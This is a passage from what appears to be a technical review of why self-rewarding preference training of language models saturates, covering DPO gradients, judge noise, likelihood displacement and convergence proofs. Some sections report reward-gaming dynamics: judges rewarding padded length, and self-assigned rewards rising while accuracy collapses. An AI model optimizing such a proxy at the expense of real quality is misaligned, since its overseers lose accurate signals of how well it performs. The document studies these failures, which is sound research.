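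The five-point rubric makes this problem worse because scores bunch near the top. When Yuan and colleagues prepared their grading examples, so many answers received a 4 that they discarded some of those examples to reduce the skew. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, Wang and colleagues note that as the model improves, its answers "tend to achieve consistently high scores".

Averaging several gradings reduces ties. With three gradings, the possible averages are a third of a point apart, and with the 11 that Wu and colleagues used, they are about 0.09 apart. They chose 11 because more gradings did not improve the match with human judgments in their early experiments. Averaging can't separate answers that get the maximum score of 5 every time.

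The same ceiling may have affected the ninefold fall in the score gap, since GPT-4o-mini used this rubric too. Once the chosen answer scores close to 5, further progress can raise only the rejected answer's score, so the gap shrinks even if the chosen answer is still improving. Asking GPT-4o-mini to compare the two answers directly would avoid the ceiling and show how often the chosen answer was better, which matters more for DPO than the average gap.

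## Mathematics of near-identical answer pairs and noisy labels

Similar answers and judge errors both reduce how much a model can learn from a training pair. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, Wang and colleagues argue that the DPO gradient vanishes as the two answers grow alike, which stalls training. Their proof has gaps, and small gradients alone would not stall training with the optimizers used for most language models. A stronger explanation is that the real difference in quality between the answers shrinks while the judge's errors stay the same size. Training on similar pairs can also raise the probability of answers outside the pair, which could make the model worse.

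### The gradient of one pair

Let $\Delta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and the derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's probabilities change with $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

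The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the model has no preference beyond the reference's and drops to 0.12 when $\Delta$ reaches 2, so pairs the model has already learned count for less. The bracket sets the direction of the update. It is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's.

### The bound in Theorem 1

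Wang and colleagues concentrate on the bracket. They give each answer a representation $h$, a list of numbers inside the model, and assume that the gradient of the log-likelihood changes smoothly with $h$. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\bigl\|\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr\|\;\le\;C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

The proof first assumes that answers and their representation vectors match one to one. It then rewrites the probability of an answer as the probability density of its vector times a volume factor, which drops out of the gradient. Finally, it applies the mean value theorem along the straight line from $h_l$ to $h_w$. The gradient changes by at most $C$, its maximum rate of change on that line, times the line's length, so the bracket goes to zero if the two representations converge.

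In a linear softmax model, the gradient difference equals the difference in features exactly. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use such a model to analyze DPO. Each answer has a fixed feature vector $\varphi(x,y)$, and training changes only a coefficient vector $v$, which starts at zero:

$$p_v(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,v\cdot\varphi(x,y)}}{Z_v(x)},\qquad \nabla_v\log p_v(y\mid x)=\varphi(x,y)-\bar\varphi_v(x)$$

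Here $\bar\varphi_v(x)$ is the average feature vector over all answers to the prompt. It is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels and leaves $\varphi_w-\varphi_l$ in the bracket. If the chosen answer has features (1, 0) and the rejected one (0, 1), the difference is (1, −1), with length 1.41. If the rejected answer instead has features (0.9, 0.1), the difference is (0.1, −0.1), with length 0.14.

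Both differences point in the same direction, so training on the similar pair moves the model the same way, in steps a tenth as long. A learning rate ten times higher would make up for the shorter steps.

### Gaps in the vanishing-gradient argument

The weight can't explain the loss of signal, because every DPO round starts with the trained model equal to its reference, which gives every pair a starting weight of 0.5, however different its answers are. Wang and colleagues list the weight's approach to 0.5 as the reward difference approaches zero among the problems of the plain loop, but pairs in their own method also start at 0.5, even though the rejected answer often comes from the model as it was before the loop. A large positive reward difference makes the weight smaller, whereas they write that a wider quality gap keeps the difference large and the gradient therefore strong. Similar pairs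 keep a weight near 0.5 for longer because their reward difference grows more slowly.

Texts form a countable set and the vectors a continuous space, so the one-to-one map between them can't exist, and almost every point on the line from $h_l$ to $h_w$ corresponds to no text. The volume factor requires a derivative of $h$ with respect to text, which doesn't exist either. That factor drops out of the gradient only if the map from text to vectors doesn't depend on $\theta$, but training changes the model's internal features. The constant $C$ is finite for each pair separately, but for the gradient to vanish, $C$ must stay bounded as the pairs grow more alike.

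That may fail because two answers can mean nearly the same thing and still produce a sizable gradient. At the first word where they differ, the preceding text is identical, so the model's internal state $a$ is identical too. The output layer turns this state into a score for every word, and the gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to that layer is $(\mathbf{1}_{\text{word}}-p)\,a^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{word}}$ has a 1 for that word and 0 for all others and $p$ lists the predicted probabilities. Subtracting the gradients of the two words cancels $p$ and leaves a matrix of size $1.41\,\|a\|$, even if the words are synonyms. Later words add their own terms, which may offset some of this but need not cancel it.

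The optimizer weakens the argument further. AdamW, the usual choice for training language models, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, both quantities shrink tenfold and the step stays almost the same. The step does shrink when gradients from different batches point in different directions and cancel, so the strength of the signal relative to the noise matters more than its absolute size. Wang and colleagues list their learning rate and batch size but no optimizer, so applying this to their runs is an inference.

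Cai and colleagues measured gradient strength directly, in a different kind of DPO training. They trained coding models to prefer correct answers by GPT-4o over failing answers, and changed only the source of the failing answers. For a 14-billion-parameter student, they measured the rejected answers' average gradient at the start of training on 128 prompts:

| Source of the rejected answers | Gradient strength | Problems solved after training (%) |
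|---|---|---|
| The student itself | 1.56 | 58.2 |
| The student's original model, before it learned from GPT-4o's answers | 2.28 | 59.6 |
| Four smaller models | 2.12 to 3.15 | 61.6 to 62.6 |

The student's own answers gave the weakest gradient and the worst result, which fits the vanishing-gradient argument. But the original model's answers gave a gradient within the range of the smaller models' and still trained a clearly worse student. Cai and colleagues conclude that gradient strength alone doesn't explain the difference.

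They also use the fact that the gradient of a model's log-probability, averaged over answers sampled from that model, is exactly zero, because its probabilities sum to one. This identity matters more for self-rewarding training. At the start of a round, the average update is $\beta/2$ times the difference between the average chosen gradient and the average rejected gradient. In the plain loop, both answers come from the model itself. If the judge chose between them at random, both averages would be zero apart from sampling noise, however much the answers differed. Everything the model learns in the plain loop therefore comes from the judge's selection.

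### The true gap behind the judge's scores

Suppose an answer's quality is a weighted sum of its features, $q=u\cdot\varphi$. Then the component of $\varphi_w-\varphi_l$ in the direction of higher quality has length $(q_w-q_l)/\|u\|$, so on average the push toward better answers is proportional to the true quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The DPO loss doesn't include the judge's scores, but the true gap still matters because it is part of the difference between the answers' features.

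To calculate that gap, suppose the model samples $N$ answers whose true quality $q$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The judge gives each answer a score $m=q+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $e$. The errors are independent of quality and of each other.

The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. Let $d_N$ be the average distance between the largest and smallest of $N$ standard normal draws. The average score gap between the best-scored and worst-scored answers is $d_N\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants* lists $d_4$ as 2.06 and $d_7$ as 2.70.

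A high score partly reflects a lucky error, so the expected true quality lies closer to the average than the score does:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid m]=\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the same formula for a measured reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise. It is exact here because quality and error are both normally distributed, and it need not hold for other distributions. Multiplying the reported gap by the same fraction gives the true gap of the selected pair:

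$$\mathbb{E}[q_w-q_l]=d_N\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

The table shows how the results change as four answers grow closer in quality, with the judge error fixed at 0.5. The last column is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is actually better.

| Quality spread $s$ | Gap the judge reports | True gap | True gap with a perfect judge | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 1.84 | 2.06 | 97% |
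| 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 76% |

When the spread falls to a quarter, the true gap falls to an eighth, but the reported gap only halves. Even if all four answers were equally good, the judge's errors alone would produce an average reported gap of 1.03. The loop therefore can't detect the problem from its own scores.

When the true quality gap between two answers shrinks, wording differences unrelated to quality don't shrink with it. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise only by the square root of the number of pairs, so if the signal is an eighth as large and the noise per pair is unchanged, training needs about 64 times as many pairs to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. AdamW's rescaling doesn't help, because it enlarges the signal and the noise together.

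Sampling more answers helps only a little. Going from four to seven widens every gap by 31 percent, and each further answer adds less. Removing the judge's errors helps more. At a spread of 0.25, a perfect judge would raise the true gap from 0.23 to 0.51. But that is still only a quarter of the gap at a spread of 1 with the same judge, because the answers are closer in quality.

Under the same assumptions, the size of a judge's errors can be calculated from its accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) relates accuracy to true reward by applying this model to the difference between two sampled answers. For two random answers, the judge picks the better one with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(s/e)$. The judges in *CREAM* ranked at most about 70 percent of pairs correctly, which corresponds to an error 1.4 times as large as the quality spread. At that error level, about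 a third of the gap between the judge's scores reflects a real difference in quality.

The formula also helps interpret the ninefold fall in the score gap that GPT-4o-mini measured on Llama 3.1 8B. If the outside grader's errors are independent of the model's own, its average gap estimates the true one. Starting from a spread of 1 and an error of 0.5, a ninefold fall would require the spread to drop to 0.23 or the error to rise to about 10, if only one of them changed. With an error of 10, the model's judge would be right on only 53 percent of random pairs. The win rate still rose in the fourth round, which would be unlikely after training on labels that poor, so most of the fall probably came from answers converging in quality. This calculation ignores the grader's five-point ceiling, which would also shrink the gap.

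### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors of this kind slow learning but don't misdirect it. Near the start of a round, a correctly labeled pair and the same pair with its label flipped push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so with a flip rate of $\epsilon$, the average push is $(1-2\epsilon)$ times the correct one. This factor is about 95 percent for the table's first row and about 50 percent for its last.

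*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for such flips with a modified loss that equals the true DPO loss on average if the flip rate $\epsilon$ is known. The correction divides by $1-2\epsilon$, so it also amplifies the noise, and it fails at $\epsilon = 1/2$, where the labels are random.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated label flips that were independent of the answers' features. When the features were normally distributed, ordinary DPO already learned the right direction, and the robust methods could improve only the scale and calibration. A better loss is therefore unlikely to help much when a self-rewarding loop has stalled because of purely random judge errors.

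Independent, normally distributed errors in the measured reward can't by themselves explain a decline in true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that if such noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with measured reward. In its experiments, true reward eventually fell, so either the noise was of a different kind or another mechanism was involved.

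Judges do make patterned errors, and their preference for long answers is the best-documented one in this literature. If the judge's error has correlation $\rho$ with true quality, the derivation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q_w-q_l]=d_N\,\frac{s^2+\rho s e}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2+2\rho s e}}$$

The true gap turns negative when $\rho<-s/e$, meaning the chosen answer is worse on average than the rejected one. This can't happen while quality varies more than the judge's error ($s>e$), because a correlation can't go below −1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves a matching result for normally distributed variables, showing that optimizing the measured score also improves the true goal if the goal varies more than the measurement error.

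The protection disappears as the answers converge. At a spread of 0.25 and an error of 0.5, any correlation below −0.5 makes the labels favor the worse answer on average, and a correlation of −0.7 gives a true gap of −0.14. Padding could produce such a correlation if the judge rewards extra length that makes answers worse. The loop would then go from slowly improving the model to making it worse, without any change in the judge. The size of this correlation in real loops is unknown, so the formula shows only that such a decline is possible.

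### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also harm a model when every label is correct. The loss falls as the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers grows, and that difference can grow while both log-probabilities fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. The lost probability must go to other answers, and the displacement is benign if those are as good as the chosen answer and catastrophic if they are much worse.

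Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show when the chosen answer loses probability. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small training step,

$$\text{change in }\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\approx\;c\,\bigl(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\bigr)$$

with a positive constant $c$. In the linear softmax model with average features of zero, the gradients are the feature vectors. A chosen answer at (1, 0) gains 1 unit against a rejected answer at (0, 1), but only 0.1 against one at (0.9, 0.1). Against (1.2, 0.1) it loses 0.2, because lowering the rejected answer also pushes down the feature that the two share. In their experiments, the rejected gradient was often the larger one, and both probabilities fell together.

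Training on two similar answers can shift probability to a third answer with the opposite meaning. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and two features, negativity and emphasis. "No" has features (1, 0), "Never" has (1.5, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0). Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the feature coefficients along the difference between the two answers' features, (−0.5, −1), which lowers the coefficients on both negativity and emphasis. A full step in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −0.5, −1.75 and +0.5. If the probabilities start at 80, 5 and 15 percent, they end at 65, 1 and 33 percent. The loss falls because "No" is now 56 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled.

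Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and words such as "No" and "Never" gained. The displacement was benign when the two answers were opposites. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

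For longer answers, they derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over all the words of the chosen and the rejected answer. The CHES score is the one-step formula with its sign reversed and internal states in place of gradients, so a higher score means more displacement. The theory covers a simplified network whose internal states are free parameters, but the score also predicted displacement in real networks. Razin and colleagues trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, and a higher score always meant a larger fall in the log-probability of the chosen answers. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their last internal states predicted the fall. The latter measure is close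 to the last-layer similarity that Wang and colleagues tracked in the self-rewarding loop.

Their main experiment closely resembles a single self-rewarding round. For each of two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, they sampled two answers per request. A separate judge labeled refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. Training was meant to make the models refuse more often, but it lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates dropped similarly on held-out prompts. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so a better judge of ties would probably not have prevented the drop.

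Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on good answers did. Keeping more than 15 percent of the pairs eliminated the benefit. In a self-rewarding loop with 4,000 prompts per round, a 5 percent filter would leave at most 200 pairs.

Displacement may be milder in ordinary self-rewarding training. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that much of the displacement there is benign. When the chosen answer to an open-ended request loses probability, many other good answers can gain it, but a mathematics problem usually has one right result, so the probability is more likely to go to wrong answers. That would fit the falling GSM8K scores in *CREAM*. Tracking the log-probabilities of the chosen answers from round to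 round would test this conjecture.

### Later work on displacement

Later papers confirm that displacement happens but disagree about its cause and how much it matters. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs, so memorizing the pairs doesn't fully explain it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes that it comes from interference between pairs. In its experiments, a training step on one pair worked as intended but also raised the likelihood of answers similar to the chosen one. Over a whole dataset, these side effects can combine to lower the likelihood of the chosen answers. Self-rewarding training could be prone to this because one model writes all the answers.

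*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which a few outlier words, whose probability drops sharply, account for much of the displacement. Adding a regularization term reduced the effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces DPO's usual measure of distance from the reference model with others that resist displacement.

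Displacement may even be useful. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a model must spread probability more evenly to learn a complex task such as general instruction following. Chosen answers often start out among the most likely, so they lose probability even when the model improves. This would explain benign displacement, but it fits the refusal experiment poorly, because those models became worse at the behavior that training rewarded.

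Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that similar pairs still contain usable information, which filtering wastes. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities fails the check, even though it could reduce the DPO loss. Length-controlled win rates improved on models from several families, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement. The method depends on correct labels, so it would not help with similar pairs that the judge has ranked the wrong way round.

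## Convergence proofs and what they leave out

Several proofs describe what a training loop converges to over many rounds, and most imply that its gains shrink towards zero. The proof closest to self-rewarding training covers a model that rewards its own most probable answers. Such a model converges within a few rounds on the answers it already preferred, whether or not they are good.

### A loop with a fixed target

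Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a loop called SPIN in the same month as self-rewarding training. SPIN uses no judge and starts from a dataset of prompts with answers. In each round the current model answers every prompt, and training uses the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the chosen one and the model's own as the rejected one. The reference is $p_t$, the model at the start of the round, and a constant $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$.

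Chen and colleagues prove that training stops once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. When the two distributions match, the difference between the answers' implicit rewards averages zero for every candidate model. The loss is a convex function of that difference, so the average loss is at least the loss at zero, about 0.69, which the current model already achieves. Conversely, if the two distributions differ, there is some $\lambda$ for which the current model does not minimize the loss.

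They also derive how far each round moves the model if training minimizes the loss completely:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

On a log scale, this multiplies the gap between the model and the data by $1-1/\lambda$ in every round, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. With $\lambda=2$, the first round closes half of the gap, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Diminishing returns follow directly from approaching a fixed target. (With $\lambda$ below one half, the same formula overshoots and the gap grows.)

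Their experiment fits this pattern. A 7-billion-parameter model started at an average of 58.14 on six tests. It gained 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about 1.0 in the next two combined, although the later rounds used twice as much synthetic data as the first. Training the model longer in the first round did not raise it to the second round's score.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance. Their target data came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated by OpenAI's models, so the limit was the quality of those models' answers.

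In plain self-rewarding training, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same model, which is the condition under which SPIN stops updating. Only the judge's labels drive further updates, and the judge changes with the model, so SPIN's theorem can't be used to predict where self-rewarding training will level off.

### A loss that never rises

In *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for self-rewarding training with the implicit reward as judge. They treat the loop as two alternating steps that minimize the sum of the supervised loss and the DPO loss. The labelling step keeps the model fixed and gives each pair the label with the smaller DPO loss, so the answer with the higher implicit reward is marked as chosen. The learning step keeps the labels fixed and minimizes the loss over the model's parameters. Neither step can raise the loss, so they conclude that it converges.

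The published proof ends with the remark that the loss is "upper bounded by 0", but a decreasing sequence needs a lower bound to converge. The error is easy to fix because both parts of the loss are at least zero.

A more serious problem is that the loss is an average over answers from the current model. The learning step changes the model, so the next round averages over different answers. The proof does not connect the loss on the new answers to the loss on the old ones, so its chain of inequalities holds only within a round. The theorem also assumes one fixed reference model. If the loop resets the reference to the current model every round, the DPO loss returns to 0.69 each time. The argument does establish convergence for a loop that keeps relabelling and relearning one fixed set of answers.

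Even in that loop, the loss can fall without the answers improving. Suppose the implicit reward of a wrong answer is 0.2 higher than that of the right one. The labelling step then chooses the wrong answer, and the loss on the pair is 0.60. If the learning step widens the difference to 2, the loss falls to 0.13, the wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the right one, and the next labelling step keeps the same label. This is compatible with the plain loop's results in *CREAM*, where Llama 3's accuracy fell in every round after the first. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't predict when gains should flatten.

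### Bounds for many rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a rate in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. In their version of the loop, the model samples two answers to each prompt, and the reward of an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $\log p_t(y\mid x)$, with no rubric or judging prompt. Their training loss fits the size of the reward difference, whereas standard DPO uses only its sign.

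The central quantity is the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_t(y_t^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^{*}(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. The inverse of an answer's probability is the average number of samples needed to see it once, so $\kappa_t$ is this number for the most likely answer, averaged over prompts. If the most likely answer has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, $\kappa_t$ is the average of 2 and 100, or 51. Its smallest value is 1, for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

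Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the model gives its own favourite a probability of at most one half. Above one half, always taking the most likely next word is certain to produce the favourite, and below it this method can miss. They prove that for some hard problem, any algorithm that trains for a single round fails at least this often:

$$\Pr\nolimits_x\left[p_1(y_1^{*}\mid x)\le\tfrac12\right]\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

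Here $n$ is the number of training samples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose among, and $\gtrsim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Intuitively, a model that spreads its probability over many answers rarely samples its most likely one, so a small dataset contains little evidence about which answer that is.

For $T$ rounds with $n$ fresh samples each, they prove an upper bound that holds with high probability:

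$$\Pr\nolimits_x\left[p_T(y_T^{*}\mid x)\le1-\delta\right]\;\lesssim\;A+B_T$$

$$A=\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{nc}},\qquad B_T=\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

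The term $B_T$ represents the effect of the starting model. Each round makes the favourites more probable, which lowers $\kappa_t$, so the next round's samples contain the favourites more often and its errors are smaller. Fu and colleagues show that the distance between $\kappa_t$ and its final level shrinks by a factor of roughly $1+\sqrt{nc}$ per round, so $B_T$ decays exponentially. The term $A$ remains because the last round learns from only $n$ samples, which leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ however good the earlier rounds were.

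Chosen numbers show the shape of the bound. Let $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$, $\kappa_0=100$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, and set the omitted factors to one:

| Rounds | Part from sampling error | Part from the starting model | Bound on the failure rate | Reduction from the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.260 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.018 | 0.218 | 0.042 |
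| 4 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.205 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.202 | 0.004 |

Each reduction is about 30 percent of the one before. More rounds can't take the bound below 0.200, but four times as many samples per round would halve that floor.

### How much the bounds explain

Fu and colleagues write that this decay matches experiments in which performance rises early and then levels off. They cite Yuan and colleagues as an example, but performance in that two-round run did not level off. A flattening upper bound on the failure rate also doesn't imply that performance levels off, because the failure rate itself can keep falling.

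The bound also shows less benefit from iteration than the exponential term suggests. Because $c$ is the lowest probability in any round, including the starting model's, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term $B_T$ is therefore never larger than $A$, and all rounds after the first can together at most halve the bound. The paper's formula for how many rounds it takes to make the starting model's influence negligible has $\log(c\kappa_0)$ in the numerator. Since $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, that logarithm is never positive, so the formula never gives a positive number of rounds. A poor starting model still affects the bound through $c$, which stays in $A$ however many rounds follow.

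For long answers, $c$ is likely to be tiny. If the most likely answer has 300 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 5 percent. At 0.9 per word, the probability is about 2 in 100 trillion. With a few thousand samples, the bound on the failure rate is then far above 1, so it rules nothing out. The theory is more informative for short answers, such as the choices in a multiple-choice test, than for the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval.

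The largest gap concerns what the failure rate measures. A model succeeds here by giving most of its probability to its own favourite, and the theorem contains no term for whether the favourite is correct. If training reaches its optimum, one round has the effect

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney with probability 0.40, Canberra with 0.35 and Melbourne with 0.25. With $\beta=0.1$, one exact round raises these probabilities to the eleventh power and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.81, 0.19 and less than 0.01. After a second round, Sydney has almost all the probability. The condition number for this prompt falls from 2.5 to 1.2 and then to 1, so training has succeeded by the theory's measure, although the model now almost always gives the wrong answer.

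If Canberra had started with a probability of 0.40, the same two rounds would have taught the model the right answer. Over many prompts, accuracy therefore moves from the average probability of the right answer to the share of prompts on which the initially most probable answer is right. That share is the ceiling of this idealized loop, and most of the change happens in the first rounds. Real rounds are much weaker, so they would approach the ceiling more slowly.

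### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They define it as any training that shifts a model towards the answers with the highest self-reward, which can be a log-probability or the model's own rating of the answer. They ask why a model that learns only from itself should improve, since it can't gain information it didn't have. They answer that a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract by sampling. In the worst case, finding a model's most likely answer is computationally intractable, although checking the likelihood of a given answer is easy. Training on the best of many samples stores the result of that search in the model.

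The condition number in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* has the same formula as the coverage coefficient that Huang and colleagues introduced earlier. The paper's single-round lower bound is also essentially theirs, rearranged to solve for the failure rate. Huang and colleagues analyze one pass of sharpening from a fixed model, so their results don't predict how gains change from round to round.

Whether sharpening improves answers is an empirical question, which the paper tests separately. On a set of mathematics problems, correct answers from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples often beat taking the most likely next word at each step. Log-probability is therefore a useful measure of answer quality in some settings, but these results do not show that it stays useful once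 a model has trained on it for several rounds.

### When more optimization makes the model worse

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested what happens when training pursues this reward for longer. They used reinforcement learning to make small models maximize the log-probability of their answers under the original model, and compared this with rewarding correct answers. These are accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B on 500 mathematics problems, where the untrained model scored 58.3 percent:

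| Reward | With early stopping | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Log-probability, all answers at a fixed length | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| Correct final answer | 66.8 | 66.9 |

During training of a related 4-billion-parameter model, the log-probability reward rose throughout, while accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. The optimizer was increasing the reward, so the fault lay in the objective. Each additional word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the most likely answer tends to be short, and the models' answers kept getting shorter. Fixing the answer length removed the collapse but left only a small gain.

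This is a counterexample to the idea that a model becomes stable by concentrating on its favourite answers, but it does not describe the declines in self-rewarding experiments. Prompted judges favour long answers, and answers in those experiments usually got longer. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which cancels much of the penalty on length. In both cases, a reward from the model itself can keep rising after quality has started to fall.

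Some theoretical work predicts a loss of variety instead. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) considers a model that trains to imitate its own output. With unlimited samples, the best successor is an exact copy, so nothing pushes the model to improve. With $N$ samples per round, the loop loses on average a fraction $1/N$ of its diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ. If $N$ is the 4,000 prompts of a typical round, five rounds remove about 0.1 percent, far too little to explain saturation. If $N$ is the four answers to a single prompt, one round removes a quarter. A language model shares what it learns across prompts, so the actual loss probably lies between these. Preference training also isn't imitation, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

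A closer analogue to self-rewarding training is a setting where preferences change with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) proves that when preferences drift towards what a model produces and stay close enough to one particular output, the odds of producing anything outside a small neighbourhood of that output shrink by a constant factor each round. The exact update also never gives probability to an output that had none at the start. A self-rewarding judge drifts in a similar way, although the proof concerns human preferences and an idealized update. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a milder outcome, in which a model only distils itself once it has used up the information it can learn from its own data. In *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025), closed loops lose entropy unless they draw on an outside source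 of variety.

Zenil and colleagues also analyze a loop that mixes outside data into every round. The share of outside data can shrink toward zero without preventing convergence, if it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the model still converges to the outside distribution, with a tenth of the original gap left after nine rounds. If the shares are the squares of these fractions, about half of the gap never closes. The calculation assumes that each round reproduces the mixture exactly, and it treats outside influence as a share of the training data. An outside judge would instead influence the loop through the labels on the model's own answers.

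## Experiments that replace the model's own judge

Experiments with other judges suggest that judge errors are not the only cause of saturation. Researchers had an outside judge label the answers and left the rest of the plain loop unchanged. The outside judges raised most scores and prevented one steep decline, but in most of these runs the gains still shrank within two to four rounds. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw the same shrinkage in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, where known correct answers decided the labels.

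Using an outside judge abandons the original aim of improving a model without outside feedback. These runs are therefore more useful for finding the cause of saturation than for fixing it.

### Outside judges in the plain loop

In *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues include an "Oracle" variant in which InternLM2, a specialized reward model, scores the answers instead of the model's own implicit reward. The answer keys to the training questions make InternLM2's scores more accurate. Zhou and colleagues use Skywork-Reward-8B, a reward model that ranks highly on several tests of judges. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, Wang and colleagues use AutoJ, a judge model from 2023, in versions with 6 and 13 billion parameters.

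The table compares these judges with the models' own. The Llama 3 and Llama 2 rows show average accuracy on the five *CREAM* tests, and the other rows show length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, all in percent.

| Model | Judge | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
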